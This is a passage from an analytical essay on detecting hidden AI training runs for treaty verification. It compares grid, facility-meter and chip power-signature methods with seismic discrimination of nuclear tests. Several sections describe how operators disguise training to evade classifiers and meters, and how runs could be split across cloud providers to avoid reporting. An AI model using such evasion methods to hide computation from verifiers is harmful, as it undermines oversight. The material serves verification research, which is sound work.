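Two studies have simulated how AI training could affect a grid. Ko and Zhu used simplified models of the Western grid and part of the Eastern one, and added data centres of one gigawatt each. They treated 80 percent of each site's demand as steady and 20 percent as fluctuating AI work, most of it a single large training run. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) used three smaller test grids and represented training as a load that switches between two levels.

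| Study | Model grid | Assumed AI load | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and Zhu | Western, 60.8 GW of demand | Seven 1 GW sites | Grid frequency swings by up to 0.2 Hz from peak to trough |
| Ko and Zhu | Northeastern, 27.7 GW | Three 1 GW sites | Up to about 0.1 Hz |
| Krajacic and colleagues | Four connection points, with a weak link to a larger grid | One site averaging 150 MW and swinging 80 MW either way | Voltage oscillations grow until the system becomes unstable |
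| Krajacic and colleagues | Fourteen generators in five areas | Two sites in one area, each swinging 5 MW either way | Voltage oscillation doubles if the sites are in step, and nearly disappears if they are half a cycle apart |

A swing of 0.2 Hz is very large, since Chaudhary and colleagues treat a deviation of 0.05 Hz as the most a grid should tolerate. But Ko and Zhu's Western model had natural oscillations near 0.85, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz that were already unstable before the AI load began to fluctuate. Grid operators would try hard to avoid running a real system in that state. When Ko and Zhu replaced seven generators with renewable sources, the instability near 1 Hz disappeared and the swings became smaller, even though the grid had less rotating mass to steady it.

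These studies are about when training would endanger a grid, and a much weaker signal might be enough for detection. They still show that the grid's response is a poor guide to the size of the load. In one of Krajacic and colleagues' tests, a lightly damped grid became unstable once the load swung by about 41 megawatts either way at the grid's natural frequency. The limit rose to 75 megawatts when the load's frequency was 10 percent lower, and to 136 when it was 10 percent higher. Also, a sensor at the point where the two sites' oscillations nearly cancelled would register almost nothing while both were training at full speed.

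Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, reports that engineers at Dominion, the main utility in Virginia's data-centre region, noticed power swings at about 0.40 Hz and at first took them for a stability problem. A year of recordings showed that data-centre workloads were switching on and off at that rate, though Cheerla does not say whether the work was AI training. In another case, an oscillation at about 14.7 Hz came from an area full of data centres and lasted roughly two hours. The facility's owner confirmed that backup power equipment had caused it. Changes in computing load can therefore produce measurable swings on the grid, but the utility needed long records from its own network to identify their source.

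### A meter at the data centre

The best detection figures come from a sensor much closer to the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a tamper-evident meter that an outside verifier owns and attaches to the facility's power supply. In its scenario, the operator has declared that the site runs inference but may secretly be training models there.

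All the power traces in their detection tests are simulated. The training traces follow Ko and Zhu's model, with a slow drift added to the step length because one overheating chip can delay all the others in a real run. For inference, they built their own model from published descriptions of how inference systems schedule requests, and they have not checked it against measured power. In the standard test, the main job accounts for 90 percent of the AI work's peak power, and a mixture of small training and fine-tuning jobs accounts for the rest. The detector has to decide whether the main job is training or inference.

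The method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then looks for a peak that persists from frame to frame and moves only slowly, a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. Power fluctuates more in total during simulated inference than during training, but the fluctuation is spread over many frequencies and leaves no lasting peak.

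When set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of traces without a large training run, the detector found every run whose step length was steady or drifted moderately, and 96 percent of those with the most drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. An ordinary electricity meter is far too slow, since it records cumulative use at coarse intervals.

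Running other work alongside the main run did little to hinder detection in these tests. The small background jobs changed the detection rate by at most two percentage points. The detector also raised an alarm in every test where the main run's share of the AI power was as low as 20 percent, but other training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest, so it may have been responding partly to those. In a separate test, three other classifiers flagged every run even though unrelated work took up half the load.

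Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways in which an operator might disguise training. The detector still found at least 95 percent of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. The most effective disguise, a variant they tested separately, hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows. Over a full day of metering, however, the detector found 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. In an experiment with a very small language model, this disguise also required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

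False alarms are the more serious weakness. Five kinds of non-training load, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a power controller switching on and off, looked like training in at least 97 percent of traces. An alarm therefore shows only that something at the site has a training-like schedule.

These results also do not give a detection threshold in megawatts. The simulation uses the power of a single chip board as its unit, and detection depends on how strong the training rhythm is relative to the other loads behind the same meter. A sensor on the grid would have to pick out the same rhythm from the demand of a whole region.

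### Smoothing for the grid's sake

Data-centre operators have ordinary reasons to suppress these swings, which can damage electrical equipment and disturb the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that fills the low-power gaps in a training run with extra work, and demonstrates it on a large training cluster. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, describes capacitors that absorb swings shorter than a second and Nvidia firmware that controls how quickly power rises and falls. *EasyRider* puts batteries and filters in each rack of chips to spread a change lasting milliseconds over thirty seconds or more. A cycle that slow has a frequency well below the natural frequencies of the North American grids.

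Some of this equipment targets the part of the signal that would travel furthest. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) simulates batteries and capacitors tuned to remove power variation around 0.5 Hz, the frequency at which its model grid was most vulnerable. In the simulation, this protected the grid better than general smoothing.

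Utilities have begun to require such measures. Southern Company, which serves part of the southeastern United States, limits the power swings of any large load to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. The limit applies at the point of connection and does not rise with the size of the site. A cluster of 100,000 chips and one of a million could both comply, and a sensor on the grid might then register the same swing from each, so the size of the signal would no longer indicate the size of the training run.

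Muffling a nuclear test takes a large underground cavity, and digging one is suspicious. A data centre can install batteries to steady its demand without raising suspicion, because its utility asked it to. A verifier could place a second meter between the batteries and the chips, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest, but that requires even more access to the site.

### Who could state a threshold

A utility with fast meters at a data centre's grid connection could state the smallest power swing, in megawatts, that it can detect, because it knows which site it is measuring and can learn the normal background from its records. Few utilities seem ready to monitor sites this way continuously. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) says that existing grid monitoring cannot detect synchronised AI loads as they happen, and proposes comparing readings from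 several substations to find demand that rises and falls together. The method might also help link sites that share a training run, provided they stay closely synchronised. But it uses the grid operator's data, so a foreign government would depend on the host country to supply them.

Someone elsewhere on the same grid could calculate a rougher threshold. Chaudhary and colleagues derive the number of H100s that would move a grid's frequency by 50 millihertz (mHz). In their model of the New England grid, which has a natural frequency of 0.6 Hz, this takes 66,900 chips at resonance if damping is light and 222,900 if it is strong. Since the response is proportional to the number of chips, the 8,000 chips of the year-long reference run would move the frequency by 1.8 to 6 mHz. With intermediate damping, they would move it by 3.6 mHz, but lengthening each training step from 1.67 to 2 seconds reduces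 this to 0.9 mHz.

This formula is the nearest equivalent to the one seismologists use to relate magnitude to yield, but it is much less stable. The rock beneath a test site stays the same between tests, whereas a grid's damping changes with demand and with which power stations are running, and a developer can change the length of a training step for ordinary engineering reasons. The formula also doesn't account for background noise. Attaching a probability to a threshold would require measuring how much the grid's frequency normally varies at each oscillation rate. However, a training run repeats its signal for months, so an observer could average over far more data than a single explosion provides.

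No training run, however large, can be detected through these oscillations from outside the connected grid. Separate grids do not run in step, and the direct-current links that join some of them do not automatically pass the oscillations on. The Florida disturbance spread through the Eastern grid, one of several in North America, and no power line joins North America to China. An instrument in California would therefore register nothing from a training run in Inner Mongolia, whereas a seismic station can record an explosion from 9,000 kilometres away. A government might record the grid's frequency from inside its own embassy, which draws power from the host country's network, but it would learn nothing about a data centre that generates its own electricity and has no grid connection.

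## Telling explosions from earthquakes and training from other computing

A rhythm on a power grid may come from a training run or from something else. Seismologists have a similar difficulty, because earthquakes and mining blasts shake the ground far more often than nuclear tests do. The fifth of the seven conditions is that the physics of the source distinguishes it from lookalikes. Seismologists can tell the sources apart by how the rock moves. Researchers have looked for a comparable sign of AI training in the electricity that individual chips draw, and in 2026 several of them tested whether it survives deliberate disguise.

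### How explosions and earthquakes move the ground

An explosion pushes rock outward, while in an earthquake rock slides along a fault, so the two produce different mixes of waves. Explosions efficiently produce P waves, the fastest type, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel. Earthquakes more efficiently produce S waves, which shake the rock from side to side and travel about 60 percent as fast as P waves, and surface waves, which spread along the ground instead of passing through the Earth's interior.

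The National Research Council describes three ways to use these differences, which seismologists call discriminants:

- **Depth.** An event that is definitely deeper than about 10 kilometres is unlikely to be an explosion, since nobody could easily place a device there.
- **Body waves against surface waves.** A shallow earthquake has a larger surface-wave magnitude than an explosion with the same body-wave magnitude.
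- **P waves against S waves.** At high frequencies and distances below about 1,600 kilometres, the ratio of the two can identify explosions as small as a few tons.

None of these methods works everywhere. The surface waves of a small event may be too weak to measure above the background noise. In parts of the Middle East, the rock weakens S waves more than P waves, so analysts need a stronger signal to identify an event than to detect it. Where both kinds of wave travel well, one or two nearby stations may be enough to identify a small explosion, while locating it takes at least three, so the threshold for identification can be as low as that for detection.

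### The Australian study of 140 explosions

Seismologists can also work backwards from the waves to the forces at the source. They describe these forces with a moment tensor, a set of six numbers. Three represent pushes or pulls along the vertical, north–south and east–west axes, and the other three represent shearing. In simplified form,

pure explosion = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)

one kind of earthquake = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

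The explosion pushes equally along all three axes. The earthquake pushes along one and pulls along another, so its first three numbers add up to zero. This is true for slip on a fault of any orientation, because slip doesn't change the rock's volume. If we treat each set of six numbers as a direction in six-dimensional space, a pure explosion is always at right angles to pure slip.

A real explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which adds an earthquake-like component. *Inversion Methods for Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions* (2025) also notes that, for shallow sources, the recordings may not be enough to determine all six numbers.

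Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge (2024), in *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere*, found a better way to sort such imperfect cases. They scaled every event to the same overall size, so that each became a point on the surface of a higher-dimensional sphere. Explosions and earthquakes each formed an elongated cluster on this surface, rather than the round one that earlier methods had assumed. A classifier that allowed for this shape correctly identified 99 percent of explosions and 98 percent of earthquakes in records from the western United States.

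Hoggard, of the Australian National University, said the success rate for the 140 explosions had previously been 82 percent, according to LabOnline's *Underground nuclear tests now 99% detectable, scientists say* (2024). The new method reduced the number of missed explosions from about 25 to two. It also identified all six North Korean tests. The Earth science magazine Eos reports that older methods had misclassified some of those from 2016 and 2017.

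The explosions appear to come from a catalogue described in *Graphic 'beach ball' representations calculated for U.S. underground nuclear tests* (2021), which contains 130 nuclear and 10 chemical explosions in Nevada. The method missed two, a 1983 nuclear test code-named Crowdie and a 2018 chemical explosion in a deep borehole. With two misses in 140, the true miss rate could be as high as about 5 percent. The method separates explosions from earthquakes but does not separate nuclear explosions from chemical ones. Hoggard told Eos that no single method had been completely successful and that the aim was to have several.

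The North Korean result may matter more than the percentages, even though it covers only six tests. The method, developed on American events, still worked in North Korean rock because an explosion pushes outward there too.

### What a chip's power draw reveals

A chip training a model repeats three stages: a forward pass, which runs the model on data; a backward pass, which calculates how the weights should change; and an optimizer update, which changes them. Inference uses only forward passes. Each stage loads the chip differently, so the current the chip draws may show which kind of work it is doing.

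In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself. Both teams used labelled examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings into categories.

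| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | External probe taking 10 million readings a second | Nine built-in readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second |
| Hardware | One H200 | Nine models of Nvidia chip |
| Data | 930 recordings of five seconds each | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours in total |
| Accuracy | 97 percent | 98.2 percent |

The 930 recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55 percent of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on language models it had not seen before, so it had not just memorised how each one behaved. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip moves a lot of data in and out of memory but does comparatively little arithmetic, so the current briefly dips. However,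 their inference recordings included only the reading of prompts, not the generation of answers, which is a large part of what a commercial AI service does.

Rahman and Tajdari tested a harder mix, which included 421 runs of disguised training. Their classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the non-training work as training. After being trained on eight models of chip, it classified ordinary work on the ninth with more than 99 percent accuracy. But built-in readings pass through software that the operator controls, so this method also needs hardware that prevents anyone from falsifying them. Either kind of monitoring requires the host's consent.

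### Results against disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings using four ways of disguising training. They fitted the classifier to three and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each disguise. It caught at least 99 percent of training in three of the four cases. In the remaining case, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate was 48 to 88 percent. An extra rule raised the rate to at least 98 percent, but they had designed it with that disguise in mind, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect disguises nobody has thought of yet.

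Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between devising new disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them, producing 20 families of disguise. When they left each family out of training in turn, the classifier identified the unfamiliar disguises with an average accuracy of 92.2 percent, though accuracy fell below 90 percent for five families.

The hardest disguises to detect came in the last round, when the evader could study the previous classifier's internals. Some of them escaped that classifier up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had seen, but only 43 to 87 percent of the last-round disguises it had not seen. It did better when training was spread over several chips, detecting at least 99.6 percent. That is encouraging because any run that matters for a treaty would use thousands of chips, but the experiments used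 no more than eight.

Both studies found that classifiers detect disguises in their training data very well but are less reliable on new ones. A verifier would therefore have to keep finding new disguises at least as fast as operators do.

### Looking for undeclared work instead

A verifier could avoid that race by recording the normal signature of each permitted activity and flagging anything that departs from it, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests. The verifier would then need no examples of cheating. The suggestion is plausible because a large share of chips will probably run a small number of popular models, each of which may have a recognisable signature.

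Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200, recording 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small language model, used it for inference, did unrelated work or sat idle. A statistical model fitted only to the declared activities (idling, reading prompts and generating text) then scored how unusual each five-second window looked.

The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows containing prohibited training, including training hidden in five ways. To imitate continuous monitoring, Kimpson had the monitor raise an alarm only when three of the last five overlapping windows were suspicious. On the test day, this monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. The monitor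 raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

These are the best detection results so far, but they come from a model with 168 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than the one-trillion-weight model in the reference run. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor, and the hardest one to detect scored only slightly above the alarm threshold.

The method also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left the idle state out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that, but other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss all 188 episodes without raising any alarm on declared work. A lack of alarms therefore proves little unless the verifier has supervised the recordings. The verifier should also test the monitor with work known to be training, including types that closely resemble the declared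 work.

Even when the monitor works properly, an alarm means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

The same study found that a classifier may not transfer well even between similar laboratories. Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to the new recordings, which were made with the same kind of chip and probe as theirs. The version trained to resist disguises detected all three runs of one type of hidden training, but it also labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other version wrongly flagged only 2.4 percent of prompt reading but completely missed the hardest hidden run. The seismic method, by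 contrast, needed no examples of North Korean explosions to recognise the North Korean tests.

### A thousand false alarms an hour

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable for a single chip. If a verifier monitored 10,000 chips independently at the same rate, the result would be

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour,

or about 27,000 a day. Suppose one chip in the building also did some secret training each day and the monitor always caught it. Only about one alarm in 27,000 would then be genuine. The monitor would have performed perfectly on the training, and inspectors would still learn almost nothing from an individual alarm.

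The actual rate could be much lower or higher, because the estimate is based on a single false alarm, which occurred during 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. Kimpson monitored only 0.475 hours of text generation. No false alarm occurred, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of 6.3 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 busy chips would produce 63,000 false alarms an hour. If the telemetry classifier's error rate of 3.06 percent applied to every half-minute of legitimate work, it would also generate about 37,000 false alarms an hour across 10,000 chips.

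Seismologists have this problem on a far smaller scale. The National Research Council counts about 21 seismic events a day above magnitude 4. If nearly all were earthquakes and the Australian method misclassified 2 percent of them, it would wrongly flag about 150 a year. Analysts can examine that many individually, and an event's depth or its other waves will often show whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

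A verifier could reduce false alarms by reacting only when many chips look suspicious at once. Suppose false alarms occur independently and each lasts ten seconds. At 1,100 alarms an hour, about three of the 10,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, and the number would reach 20 by chance only about once a century. Even at 63,000 alarms an hour, about 175 chips would be in alarm at a time, and the number would almost never reach 300. A training run on 8,000 chips would far exceed either level.

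Pooling readings over time also helps. Kimpson and colleagues reached a false alarm rate of one in a thousand with a full day of simulated facility-level readings. At that rate, 100 sites would produce about one false alarm every ten days.

Pooling works well against random errors, but chips in the same data centre tend to produce the same errors because they often run the same software. An update could change the power draw of thousands at once. When Kimpson built a set of reference recordings from a few minutes of one day's text generation, checking against that set flagged 29 percent of text generation on other days. If that happened across a data centre, thousands of chips could look suspicious together with no training under way. Recording each activity over several days made the signature much more stable, but the verifier would probably have to repeat the recordings whenever the operator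 introduced a new model or changed its software.

### When training consists mostly of inference

All these methods rely on training being different from inference, but a model trained by reinforcement learning runs inference during training to produce its attempts, known as rollouts. This can take up most of the training time.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent of the time for each training step. The paper's own measurements, on shorter answers, gave 49 to 58 percent. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts can use 70 percent of computing resources when answers can be up to 16,000 tokens long.

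Developers increasingly use separate groups of chips to generate rollouts and to update the weights, and *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that work this way. Suppose a developer divided 8,000 chips like this and assigned 85 percent to rollouts. A perfect classifier would label 6,800 chips as doing inference and 1,200 as doing training, even though all 8,000 would be contributing to the same training run.

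The share of FLOP can differ greatly from the share of time. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the total as

total FLOP = rollout FLOP + update FLOP + reward FLOP,

where the reward is the score given to each attempt. The usual rule of six FLOP per weight per training token consists of two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Generating a token takes about two. If the model learns once from every token it generates, and scoring costs little, rollouts account for 2 / (2 + 6), or 25 percent, of the FLOP. They can still take most of the time, because memory speed limits text generation more than arithmetic does. If the developer discards nine-tenths of the generated tokens, the rollout share rises to 2 / (2 + 0.6), or 77 percent.

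A compute threshold that covers everything contributing to a model's capabilities would have to include the rollouts. An observer who counted only the chips that appeared to be training would then underestimate the compute used, by an amount that depends on how the developer organised the run.

Rollouts may still be distinguishable from commercial inference. Gholipour and colleagues point out that rollouts use the same software but follow a different schedule. A reinforcement learning system may have to wait for the slowest attempt in each batch, and it regularly sends updated weights to the chips that generate text. A monitor could look for these patterns, although running generation and training in parallel makes the waiting less pronounced. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included reinforcement learning among their workloads.

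Comparing chips with declared signatures does not obviously solve the problem either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a model will look much the same whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. That protects users' privacy, but it also means that a chip generating answers for customers could look much like one generating answers that will later be used to train the model. The chip's power draw does not show how the answers are used afterwards.

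*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary", partly because models can become more capable by doing more computation during inference. An agreement could instead limit all large-scale AI computing, but that would also restrict ordinary commercial services.

### Physics that nobody can rewrite and programs that operators write

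A nuclear tester can choose the site, the depth and the rock. The National Research Council cites an earlier finding that only two ways of concealing a test were plausible, muffling it in a cavity and hiding it among mining blasts, and that both would be difficult. Each makes an explosion harder to notice or to recognise as nuclear, but the device still pushes outward on whatever surrounds it.

An AI operator has more freedom, because it writes the program that the classifier is meant to recognise. It can reorder the calculations, change their timing or use a different number format, and may still get a useful model. Its choices also affect how much energy each operation uses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on Nvidia A100 chips, depending largely on the number format and the data.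 The same total energy could therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

They then asked how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, even if the verifier knew that the chip had done the declared work in the declared number format. The upper bound was 1.16 times the most computation the chip could do in that format. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. In an experiment, the chip did hidden work equal to 0.41 of its capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run.

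Further restrictions reduced the bound to 0.059. The verifier would have to repeat the declared work on its own hardware and know the original chip's clock speed, which no current method can establish. The hidden work would also have to resemble one of two types the researchers had measured, and the chip must not have been in its lowest-power idle state.

Even 0.059 amounts to a lot of computing at a large site. At Google's Omaha site, with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, 5.9 percent of peak capacity would be about 3.7 × 10^26 operations a year, enough for more than three reference runs. This calculation is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their result to whole data centres.

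Rahman and Tajdari argue that operators have less freedom than this suggests, because the program still has to do the arithmetic of training. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same number. An operator can change when that energy is used, but cannot avoid using it without giving up the step that changes the weights. They think energy-based features will become more useful as operators learn to defeat the others.

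The argument holds if the number of tokens is known, but a meter does not count tokens, and an operator who trains on one million could claim to have run inference on three million. To challenge that claim, a verifier would need a way to check how much inference took place, such as records of the requests and the ability to repeat some of them. Even then, the verifier would have to know fairly precisely how much energy each operation uses.

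The constraint does make hidden training less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. At those rates, a year-long reference run would need about 11,000 to 26,000 chips instead of 8,000. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise against a facility's power meter also had a large overhead. A government might accept either penalty, but the extra chips or time would give outsiders other chances to notice.

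These figures are the overhead of particular disguises, and a better disguise could have less. Nobody has used the arithmetic of training alone to derive a minimum overhead for hiding it. Seismologists can use the outward push of an explosion to calculate what its seismic signal should look like, whereas a verifier of AI training has to keep testing its monitor against new programs.

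## Steady earthquakes and growing computing as background

An imperfect classifier makes more mistakes when it has more lookalikes to sort. The sixth of the seven conditions is therefore that the background is steady and monitors have measured it. Earthquakes have occurred at about the same rate for as long as good records have existed. By contrast, the world's computing capacity for AI has recently grown by a factor of two and a half to three each year, and outsiders know little about what most of it is used for.

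### Twenty-one events a day

About 21 seismic events a day exceed body-wave magnitude 4.0, and the National Research Council puts the increase at about tenfold for each unit of magnitude below that. In symbols,

events per day above magnitude m ≈ 21 × 10^(4 − m).

The rule is approximate. The British Geological Survey's *Are earthquakes on the increase?* lists about 800 earthquakes a year between magnitudes 5 and 5.9, 6,200 between 4 and 4.9, and 49,000 between 3 and 3.9, so the ratio is closer to eightfold per unit. The two sources agree well for magnitude 4 and above, where the Survey's figures add up to about 20 earthquakes a day.

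The rate has also held steady for a long time. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes?*, expects about 16 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in a typical year, based on records since about 1900. The yearly total has ranged from 6 in 1989 to 23 in 2010, but totals vary much less in percentage terms for the smaller events that make up most of a monitoring network's work. If earthquakes were independent, a yearly total of 16 would typically vary by about 4, or 25 percent, while the total of roughly 7,700 events above magnitude 4 would vary by about 90, or 1 percent. Aftershocks come in clusters, so the real variation is somewhat larger.

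Catalogues list more earthquakes than they used to, which USGS attributes to better instruments. *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased* tested whether the rate of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more had really changed since 1900, after removing aftershocks. It found that earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above had occurred at a record rate since about 2004, but that the rate had been almost as high before, and the rate of smaller ones was close to its historical average.

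Human activity can change the number of earthquakes in a region. The central and eastern United States averaged 25 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more a year from 1973 to 2008, then had 1,010 in 2015 and 130 in 2019. USGS discusses the increase under induced earthquakes, meaning those that people cause. The peak added only about 2 percent to the worldwide count at that size, and seismologists could measure the change as it happened.

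### What a lower threshold costs

Because the background is steady, a government can estimate in advance how many events analysts would have to sort if its network were more sensitive. At the global detection threshold of magnitude 3.8, or about 200 tons, the formula gives 33 events a day worldwide. At magnitude 2.8, or about 20 tons, it gives 330. For explosions this small, yield and the number of background events both change about tenfold with each unit of magnitude, so halving the detectable yield doubles the number of events to sort. Analysts would not have to sort all 330, because the lower threshold applies only to monitoring of particular regions.

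The National Research Council points out that frequent earthquakes also help monitoring, because they provide a lot of data for calibrating a network. The Middle East was hard to monitor at first because of its many earthquakes and complicated rock. Researchers used the earthquakes to map how the rock distorts seismic waves, and the usual methods of identifying explosions now work there.

Because noise at the stations is steady, seismologists can calculate how quickly detection gets harder for explosions below the detection threshold, which nobody can do for training runs. In 2007, in the parts of Asia, Europe and North Africa where rock carries waves well, the IMS had a 90 percent chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion and a 10 percent chance of detecting a 35-ton one. The National Research Council adds that the risk to a tester accumulates, so three 35-ton tests would have a 27 percent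 chance of producing at least one detection.

### Mine blasts as cover

Mining companies use several million tons of chemical explosives a year. Three million tons a year is more than 8,000 tons a day, many times the smallest yield the IMS can detect. A state might therefore hope to hide a nuclear test among the blasts in a mining region.

The National Research Council thinks mine blasts would be of limited use for hiding a nuclear test. Most are relatively small. They also have a familiar pattern in time, because miners usually set off many charges in sequence to break up the rock, whereas a nuclear device releases its energy at once. Seismologists have also studied mining regions for years, so they know what normal activity looks like in each.

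Commercial computing gives much better cover than earthquakes do, because legal workloads are often far larger than a forbidden training run. The year-long reference run needs 8,000 H100s, and Google's site in Omaha has about 25 times that capacity. Outsiders would see nothing odd if the site ran at full load every day, because demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

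### Known buildings, unknown uses

The companies best known for training frontier models use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Epoch does not fully break down the rest, but suggests that it goes to smaller developers, people running openly available models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Meta, for example, uses large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

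These shares are uncertain. Epoch could estimate OpenAI's capacity, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, because the company disclosed how much power its data centres had. At 40 percent utilisation, that capacity could complete the reference run in under two days. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, but Epoch does not know how much of that Google's AI laboratory used.

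Ownership records do not reliably show who uses AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the chips they used.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore separates the task of accounting for how known data centres are used from the task of establishing that no hidden ones exist. Satellites help with the second task. The obvious starting point for the first is the company that runs the data centre.

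### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's computing without reading the customer's data. Its billing records include the number and type of chips rented, the length of the rental, and the account that paid. The provider also handles the network traffic between the chips, which may suggest that they are being used together for training, although classifying work by traffic is prone to the same kinds of error as classifying it by power draw.

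Rental records alone set an upper limit on how much computing a customer could have done with a provider. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a customer who has rented fewer than 28 million H100-hours from a provider cannot have completed the reference run there in 16-bit arithmetic. If the customer could do everything in 8 bits, the minimum would be 14 million. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, the run would take 70 million hours. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that would cost $140 million, and few customers spend that much without the provider knowing something about them.

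A provider's records reveal more than a satellite can, because they contain the duration of the work as well as the size of the cluster. But a provider has no general reason to tell a foreign government about its customers, and an account name may not identify the person or organisation behind it. Customer-identification rules, which banks already have to follow, could help by making providers establish who their customers are. Reporting rules could also help by making providers notify a regulator when a customer's use passes a set amount.

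Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for verifying them. Five include reporting of computing use, but only two include identity checks on cloud customers. One would also restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. Identity checks matter because reports about an unidentified customer are hard to combine.

Suppose every provider had to report any customer who passed 14 million H100-hours. A customer who divided the reference run equally among ten providers would use about 7 million hours at each, so none would file a report. A regulator could catch this by pooling the providers' records, provided it knew that the ten accounts belonged to the same customer. Pooling could cover much of the market, since Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from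 63 percent in early 2024. But the owners of the other 29 percent include at least dozens of smaller cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, and that share is still more than 700 times the capacity the year-long reference run needs.

The regulator could also lower the reporting limit. When seismologists lower a threshold by one magnitude unit, they expect about ten times as many events. No equivalent rule exists for cloud customers, so the regulator could not predict how many lawful customers a tenfold lower limit would catch.

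Some computing has no independent provider. Google says that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business. It runs the other half for its own use, so asking the provider about that half means asking the developer.

### When the provider's own government is the violator

Identification and reporting rules work best for a government policing companies in its own territory. They would also help it notice a foreign organisation renting large numbers of chips from its cloud companies. An international agreement has to allow for the harder case of a government that writes these rules and breaks the agreement itself.

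A cloud company has to obey the law where it operates, so a government could order it to keep a project secret or omit it from its reports. The government could also avoid commercial providers altogether by using its own chips. Staff might still reveal the project, but a treaty partner would put little trust in the official records.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The five largest owners are all American companies. If China suspected a secret American training run, Washington could compel nearly all the providers that might have records of it. If Washington suspected a Chinese run, Chinese companies would probably hold the most useful records.

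A state that tested a nuclear device at a mine could likewise order the mine's operator to call it an ordinary blast. But foreign seismologists could ask the operator for an explanation and check it against their own recordings of how the ground moved. A foreign government that received a cloud provider's report would have nothing comparable to check it against unless it also had access to the data centre.

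### The reference run in three and a half hours

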